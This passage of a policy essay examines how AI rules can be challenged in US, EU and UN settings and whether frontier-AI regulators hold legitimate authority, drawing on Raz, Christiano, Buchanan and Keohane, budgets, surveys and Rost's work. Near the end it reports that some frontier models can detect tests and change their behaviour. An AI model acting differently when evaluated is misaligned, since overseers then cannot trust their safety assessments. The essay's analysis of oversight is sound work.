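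Developer C, which did not sue, benefits if the vacatur applies to everyone, because the law then no longer requires its framework to provide for a second test. But the Act itself still requires C to publish a framework and comply with it, so C must run both tests until it rewrites that part of the framework. If the Supreme Court accepts the government's argument about vacatur, C will have to bring its own lawsuit. It could cite B's victory, though courts in other parts of the country would not have to follow it.

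The Under Secretary's other decisions would also be in doubt, including decisions to license private assessors. An assessor's immunity from lawsuits depends on having had a licence when it assessed the model. Courts can protect people who relied on such decisions. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court found that members of the Federal Election Commission held office invalidly, but it accepted the commission's past acts and gave Congress 30 days to fix the problem. A court would probably protect the licences too, although a developer that objected to a licence in time might still get relief.

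### Challenging a rule in the EU

EU law offers a company three ways to dispute a rule.

| Route | Who can use it | When | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Member states and EU institutions; a company only if the act is addressed to it or affects it closely enough | Within two months | The court annuls the rule for everyone, normally from the start |
| Plea of illegality | A party to an EU court case about another measure, such as a fine | During that case | The court disregards the rule in that case |
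| Reference from a national court | The national court, usually at a party's request | During the national case | The Court of Justice can declare the rule invalid, and other courts must follow |

A developer fined by the Commission can sue directly, because the decision is addressed to it. Challenging the AI Act itself is much harder, because under the test from Plaumann (1963) the developer would have to show that the Act singles it out from all other companies. Delegated and implementing acts are easier to challenge, since a company need only show that they affect it directly and require no further measures.

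The Commission's regulation on model evaluations and fines appeared on 21 July 2026. The two-month period for a direct action against it, including the extra days that court rules allow, ended in mid-October. A developer that the Commission penalises in 2027 could still use a plea of illegality to argue, for example, that the Commission had no power to create its urgent measures by implementing act.

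Waiting is risky when a company could clearly have sued at once. In TWD (1994), a German textile company knew that the Commission had declared its state aid unlawful and did not sue. The Court of Justice held that the company could not dispute the decision later in a German court.

The Court of Justice held in Foto-Frost (1987) that national courts may uphold an EU measure but may not declare it invalid. If they seriously doubt its validity, they must refer the question to the Court of Justice. This route would mainly help companies that national regulators penalise over high-risk systems, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

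Challenging a fine in court does not automatically suspend it. Companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. If the company wins, the Commission repays the money with interest. After Deutsche Telekom won a €12 million reduction in a fine, the Commission refunded that amount without interest. The company won about €1.8 million more in a case that ended in 2024.

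A company that paid and did not sue usually gets nothing back. In AssiDomän Kraft (1999), the Court held that the Commission did not have to reconsider the fines that Swedish companies had accepted for a wood-pulp cartel, even though other producers had sued and won. A company that wins may still have to pay. After the 1994 judgment on the plastics manufacturers, the Commission adopted the decision again with the proper formalities, and the EU courts upheld most of the fines.

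The Court can also keep an annulled rule in force for a time. It did this in the case about sea patrols so that border guards would have rules to follow until the legislature passed new ones.

### Checking an international body

No court has general power to annul the decisions of the United Nations. The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion only if an authorised UN body asks for one, and companies cannot bring cases there.

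In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Congo or the Middle East, which they thought the UN had set up or run unlawfully. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs counted as expenses that all members must share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court decided by nine votes to five that they did. It held that when the UN takes action appropriate to one of its stated purposes, it is presumed not to have exceeded its powers. The Court added that each UN body must initially decide the extent of its own powers.

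The presumption lets the UN work without a lawsuit over every decision, but it also favours the majority. Sir Percy Spender, who agreed with the result, acknowledged in a separate opinion that majority rule might in practice allow UN bodies to exceed their powers. The Court's advisory opinion was not binding, and France and the Soviet Union still did not pay. The Assembly never took away their votes.

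A court can sometimes examine the UN's powers while deciding another case. The Security Council created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. One of its first defendants, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber held that it could consider this objection, because it had to determine whether it had jurisdiction over him, and then ruled that the Council did have the power. If states ever set up an international AI tribunal, a defendant could raise the same objection, but to accept it the judges would have to find that their own court was unlawfully created.

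Courts can also review the domestic law that carries out an international decision. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to Al-Qaeda. The EU then froze his assets by regulation, without telling him the evidence against him or giving him a hearing. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The Court stressed that it was reviewing an EU measure, not the Security Council's resolution.

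Suppose the UN Security Council ordered every state to cut off computing power to a named AI developer. The developer could not sue the Security Council, but it could challenge the EU regulation that carried out the order. If the developer won, European data centres could serve it again, but the member states would still be obliged under international law to carry out the order.

### Checking a private body

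A private standards body has no public power to exceed. Its members can sometimes sue it for breaking its own rules, but outsiders need another legal ground. In the United States, they have used antitrust law, which protects competition.

Hydrolevel made a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the standard for boilers, and an executive of one of Hydrolevel's competitors sat on one of its committees. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman approved a reply suggesting they were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, by six votes to three, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. Ross's example of the agent who sells below the agreed price rests on the same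 idea.

In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used American electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members voted 394 to 390 against allowing plastic pipes. The steel companies claimed the legal protection given to lobbying, because many governments adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two, because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result.

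AI developers whose employees write standards face the same risk. If staff from three companies used a committee to declare a rival's model unsafe without good evidence, the rival could sue the companies and perhaps the standards body. Antitrust law offers little help against a standard that is too weak, because such a standard can endanger the public without harming any competitor. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, standards bodies that notify the government of their work normally pay only the actual loss instead of the usual triple damages.

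A government can withdraw official recognition from a private body whose influence depends on it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if, for example, its plan was materially misleading or advances in technology had made its methods obsolete. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's citation. A developer cannot object itself, so it would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so.

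## When lawful power is also legitimate authority

Courts can decide whether a body had the legal power to make a rule, but not whether people ought to obey it. South Africa's parliament had the legal power to pass most of the apartheid laws, and judges enforced them. Few people today would say that black South Africans had a moral duty to comply.

A body with no legal power can also give sound instructions. The UK AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to fix anything. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that the institute found. A company that fixes such a weakness because the evidence is convincing is taking advice, and it would have the same reason to fix the weakness if a student had found it.

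An authority expects people to follow its decisions because it made them, even when they would have decided differently. Philosophers disagree about what could justify this expectation.

### Raz: authority as a service

*The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, treats authority as a service to the people who obey it. They already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as a company's moral reason not to endanger strangers. Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for people who would probably act better on those reasons by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Raz also required that deciding correctly be more important than deciding for oneself, which rules out legitimate authority over whom a person marries.

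Suppose a developer has to decide 100 times whether a model is safe to release. Left to itself, it would get 15 decisions wrong, and if it always followed the regulator, it would get 10 wrong. It might prefer to obey only when it agrees with the regulator, but then it would be acting on its own judgement every time and would make 15 mistakes again. Raz concluded that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons and is not just one more reason to weigh. (His account can make an exception for mistakes so clear that nobody needs to reopen the whole question to see them.)

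Expertise matters a great deal to legitimate authority, and it can also weaken a regulator's claim to it. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A frontier developer could make the same argument, since it usually knows its own model better than any official does. But good judgement takes more than knowledge, and the developer, unlike the regulator, loses money if it delays a release. A regulator that receives incident reports from every company may also notice dangers that no single company can see.

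One objection is that better judgement does not give anyone a right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund, who called the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argued in 2003 that Raz neglects how an authority reaches its decisions. People can object to having had no vote without thinking the decision was bad.

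Raz's defenders can reply that his account does not turn every wise adviser into a ruler, because people should decide some matters for themselves and an adviser whom nobody follows cannot coordinate anyone. They can add that fair procedures tend to produce better decisions. These replies work well for a question such as how to protect model weights from thieves, but less well for how much danger the public should accept, because people have a stake in making that decision as well as in its result.

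### Christiano: an equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people need common rules but disagree about justice and tend to favour rules that suit their own interests. Nobody can settle the disagreement by stating the right answer, because others dispute that too. Christiano argues that a society must still treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves, and that it does so by giving each an equal say in making the law. A citizen who loses a vote and then ignores the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's.

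The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano thinks a parliament has no authority to take away some citizens' right to vote or basic freedoms, because doing so openly denies that they are equals. This explains why apartheid laws could be legally valid and still not deserve obedience. He also thinks a parliament's authority weakens if one group is nearly always outvoted.

In Christiano's division of labour, citizens choose the aims of policy, and officials and experts find the means. Experts could therefore estimate the chance that a model helps someone make nerve gas, but they should not decide what benefits would justify taking that chance. This division is hard to maintain in practice, because an expert who chooses which dangers to test for also influences which dangers the public hears about.

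Richard Arneson, another philosopher, values democracy only for its results. If some other procedure protected people's rights better, he would see no reason to prefer an equal vote. Christiano can answer that people also disagree about which results are better, so anyone who imposes a less democratic procedure to get better results is imposing their own view of what is better. This answer is convincing for ordinary disagreements about tax or risk, but it is weaker when nearly everyone shares an aim, such as preventing a deliberate epidemic, and one body is plainly better at achieving it.

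### Buchanan and Keohane: institutions without a world electorate

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wrote "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006) with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind. No world electorate chooses these bodies, and Buchanan and Keohane did not expect one soon. They wanted a standard that people with different ideas of justice could use to decide which institutions to support. It has three main tests:

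- Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persistently violate the most basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit means that it provides something valuable that people would not get without it. If a clearly better institution is feasible and people could set it up without excessive cost, the existing one may fail this test.
- Integrity means that it broadly follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.

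Buchanan and Keohane also ask for the continuing consent of democratic states. They do not think this is enough, because voters find it hard to follow what officials do in a distant organisation. They therefore also want the institution to publish enough for outsiders to check its claims and argue about its goals. Experts matter mainly in this outside role, where scientists, journalists and campaign groups collect information that ordinary people could not easily find or understand.

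Critics may say that the standard is too lenient because it accepts unfair institutions as long as the alternative is worse. Buchanan and Keohane can reply that the test of comparative benefit becomes stricter as better alternatives become feasible, and that their account gives less support to an institution that refuses to discuss its own unfairness. This reply is fair in principle, but powerful members can keep a better alternative from becoming feasible, and the institution then passes the test because of their obstruction.

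### Four bodies on the three accounts

The table applies each account to a hypothetical rule.

| Body and rule | Raz | Christiano | Buchanan and Keohane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress sets safety duties for everyone who sells frontier models in the US, including a French company | Legitimate for the company if the duties help it avoid harm better than its own judgement would | Strong authority over Americans, little over the French, who have no vote | A loose fit, as Congress is not a global institution, but its treatment of foreigners would count |
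| The Under Secretary sets the minimum contents of safety frameworks | Legitimate if the office judges risk better than the companies do | Legitimate while it pursues aims that Congress chose | Depends mainly on whether the office really does the checking it promises |
| The UN Security Council orders states to protect model weights from terrorists | Plausible, as states already have reason to do this and benefit from a common rule | Weak, as five states have vetoes and many governments are not democratic | Plausible if no better body exists and the Council keeps to its own rules |
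| An industry-led committee writes a standard for testing models | Strong on how to measure, weak where profit may bias the members | Weak unless elected representatives set the aims and officials can reject the result | Depends on openness and on whether the committee is as inclusive as it claims |

The verdicts differ most on the Security Council. On Raz's account, a government with poor security might well protect its citizens better by following the Council's order than by writing its own rules. Christiano's principle concerns who had a say. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has no permanent seat. The UN had 51 founding members and now has 193, so most states joined after others had agreed on the veto. They consented, in a sense, by ratifying the Charter, but they had little chance to bargain over its terms.

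Buchanan and Keohane would look at the Security Council's record. They mention the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food and medicine. A 2005 inquiry found that more than 2,000 companies had paid the Iraqi government illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A Council order on AI would raise similar doubts about its legitimacy if permanent members enforced it against small states and ignored thefts from their own laboratories.

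Congress has a strong claim to legitimate authority at home and a weaker one abroad. The U.S. House bill would weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, but it does not specify whose benefits count. A woman in Kenya could bear part of the risk and receive almost none of the benefit. The bill would impose no duties on her, so she would have nothing to obey, but she could still object that Congress had decided how much danger to expose her to without hearing her.

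Christiano thinks that people need an equal say where nearly all of their basic interests depend on shared institutions, as in a single country, and that international ties are seldom that extensive. Frontier AI may be an exception if an accident could cross borders as easily as an epidemic. Even without a world parliament, Congress could instruct the Under Secretary to count harm abroad and to take comments from foreign governments. These steps would not give foreigners a vote, but they would partly answer the objection.

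An industry-led committee has the strongest claim to authority if legitimacy depends only on expertise, and the weakest if it depends on equality. These two accounts of legitimacy conflict less when the decision is divided. Elected representatives are better placed to decide how much danger is acceptable, and engineers are better placed to decide how to measure it. A committee that sets a pass mark for a dangerous-capability test makes both decisions, and it has much less authority to set the pass mark than to design the test.

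### Who has a seat

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. It traced 54 to companies and 24 to consultancies, together 55 per cent, or about six times the 9 per cent from civil society. Membership does not show who wrote the text, and some consultants may work for public clients.

Companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, so for Raz a high share of industry members is not a fault in itself. The danger is that members with the same commercial interest will make the same mistakes. A few more consumer representatives would help only if they had the time and technical support to find those mistakes. Christiano's objection would remain even if the standards were excellent, because most people affected by them had no comparable influence.

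Poorer countries are often absent from international AI initiatives. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries took part in all of them: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

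The choice of initiatives makes the contrast look sharper. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, whose members are those same seven countries, so no other country could have taken part in every initiative. But the figure of 118 does not depend on the G7 statement alone, and it seriously weakens any claim that these initiatives represent the world. Inviting every country to join would only partly solve this problem. ISO lets each participating country vote on AI standards, but a government that cannot pay engineers to attend meetings will have little influence on the draft.

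### What regulators can afford

A regulator needs staff who can judge what companies tell it. The closest US equivalent to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models but cannot make rules. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan.

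The British institute has almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million, and more than three times its staff. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 employees, though they also work on research funding and other policy. These budgets are small compared with those of the companies. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year on average, which is more than 200 times CAISI's budget.

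A regulator does not have to match a company's spending, because checking a model costs far less than building one. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, but his separate bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte at a House hearing that the people CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies.

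The FRONTIER Act would give most of the regulatory work to the new Under Secretary instead of CAISI. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. The bill as introduced authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office and gives it no special power to hire experts at higher salaries. Rep. Trahan's office summarises all nine sections of the bill without mentioning funding. The Under Secretary could charge some fees for handling developers' disclosure statements, but these would not obviously pay for a team able to judge frontier models.

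Congress could fund the office in a separate spending law. Otherwise, the Secretary of Commerce may not be able to find the money elsewhere. The fiscal 2026 spending package included a ban on agencies moving funds to create new programmes without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, and later packages may do the same.

An Under Secretary with no staff would have the same legal power as one with 200 experts, but on Raz's account would have little legitimate authority over companies that judged the risks better. An office that licensed assessors without reading their reports would also fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity, because it would be claiming to provide a check that did not exist.

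Money alone would not solve this, because officials can still ignore experts' advice or keep their assessments secret, which prevents outsiders from checking them. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but reports that the White House removed its chosen head after four days in April 2026 and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

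The shortage of capacity extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026, using 22 indicators. At most seven of the countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is based in China, and contributors to the study included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The study also could not count arrangements that governments keep secret, so it may understate what some of them can do.

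### Whom the public trusts

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, and in the following months 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among the experts, the figures were 53 and 55 per cent. Companies therefore cannot claim that the public prefers them to the government. But the two questions were about different tasks, so the small gap between the answers does not show whether people would choose the government or companies as a regulator.

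Pew also surveyed representative samples in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably raised its score. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI.

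These surveys measure whether people accept authority, not whether it is justified. People may trust a regulator because they know little about it, or distrust a good one because they dislike the President. Acceptance still matters in practice because rules work better when companies and users cooperate. It also gives some evidence on Christiano's question of whether people can see that institutions treat them as equals, though regulating "effectively" is not the same as treating people as equals.

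In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters surveyed said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This gives Congress a reason to act, but the poll did not measure trust in any regulator, so it does not show whom Congress should put in charge.

### Do familiar venues make rules more legitimate?

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance alone does not make people accept power. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those who hold power use it rightfully. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri therefore wants governments to shift important AI rule-making to sources of law that people already recognise, including legislatures, agencies and industry codes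 supervised by a regulator. He would also require plain explanations and a way to challenge decisions.

His argument explains why a private standards committee may have trouble winning acceptance even when its work is good. One of his examples is Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes reasoned decisions about content on the company's platforms. Such a board can make moderation fairer, but it cannot justify Meta's control over so much public speech.

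The evidence that a rule's perceived legitimacy depends on who issues it is mostly indirect. Abiri draws on research about courts, administration and platforms, and does not test one AI rule issued by different bodies. Researchers could do so with a simple experiment, showing people the same testing requirement, telling some that Congress wrote it, others that ISO did, and others that a group of AI companies did, and then asking whether a company that disagreed with the requirement should follow it. Pew's American figures suggest that any advantage for Congress might be modest, but a person can doubt that a government will regulate well and still think it has the right to try.

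One study that Abiri cites makes it harder to use acceptance as a moral standard. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) found that the forms of law alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China. This was true even of online censorship, although fair treatment had a larger effect. People can thus accept a rule because of its familiar legal form, even if Christiano would reject it. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation adopts impressive procedures that change very little.

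Abiri's proposal works better within countries than between them. Americans may recognise Congress, but Indians have no reason to regard it as their own legislature. He accepts that people in different countries will rarely recognise a single global set of rules, and suggests supplementing a model's common rules with local ones. That could suit speech or privacy, but it cannot settle how much catastrophic risk a developer may take, because a country that sets itself a stricter limit is still exposed to an accident elsewhere.

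### Can a regulator govern what it does not understand?

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those who obey have roughly similar mental powers. Raz expects people to be able to judge an authority's record, and Christiano expects them to recognise whether it treats them as equals. Under a superintelligent AI ruler, people might be unable to do either, because they could not tell whether its decisions were good or fair. Rost tests this hypothetical ruler on six conditions and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions could deal with two of these failures, but not with the public's inability to follow the reasons for decisions or its permanent dependence on a far more capable ruler.

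Frontier regulation today has the opposite gap, because the public can understand the Under Secretary, who may not understand the models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines this problem in six existing or comparable arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, with the International Atomic Energy Agency included as an analogy. Rost rated each on the same six conditions, including legitimacy and accountability, using a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing".

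He finds that secrecy is the main obstacle with simple systems, and that disclosure can remove it. Disclosure may not be enough with frontier models, because some can detect a test and change their behaviour. An official with full access to such a model could still reach the wrong conclusion about it.

Rost made all 36 ratings himself, and he offers his results as hypotheses. He also acknowledges that his cases cannot separate the effect of a capability gap from the effect of weak institutions. For example, the voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable models, but they are weak partly because companies designed them to be voluntary.

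Rost's own simplest case, the sentencing program COMPAS, suggests that institutions explain much of a system's legitimacy and accountability. COMPAS predicts reoffending only about as well as untrained volunteers, so there is no great gap in ability between it and judges. Rost still rates its legitimacy and accountability as strained, mainly because the company that makes it keeps its method secret. By contrast, he rates the accountability of the Food and Drug Administration's system for AI medical devices as strong. The FDA reviews devices before they go on sale and can order recalls.

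The British and American institutes both test frontier models, so they face a similar technical gap. Transformer found no weaknesses credited to CAISI, the American institute, in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that list the British institute's findings. This may be because developers choose what to list, or because the institutes tested different things. But the difference is also consistent with the view that money, access and political support affect how well an overseer can do its job.

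Rost's argument is stronger as a warning about particular decisions than as a general case against human regulators. An official can notice that a developer has failed to protect a model's weights or report an accident without understanding every part of the model. Approving a model as safe is harder, because the official must trust a test that the model may have detected. A legislature could require the developer to prove that its tests are reliable before relying on them, but the official would still need enough expertise to reject a bad proof.
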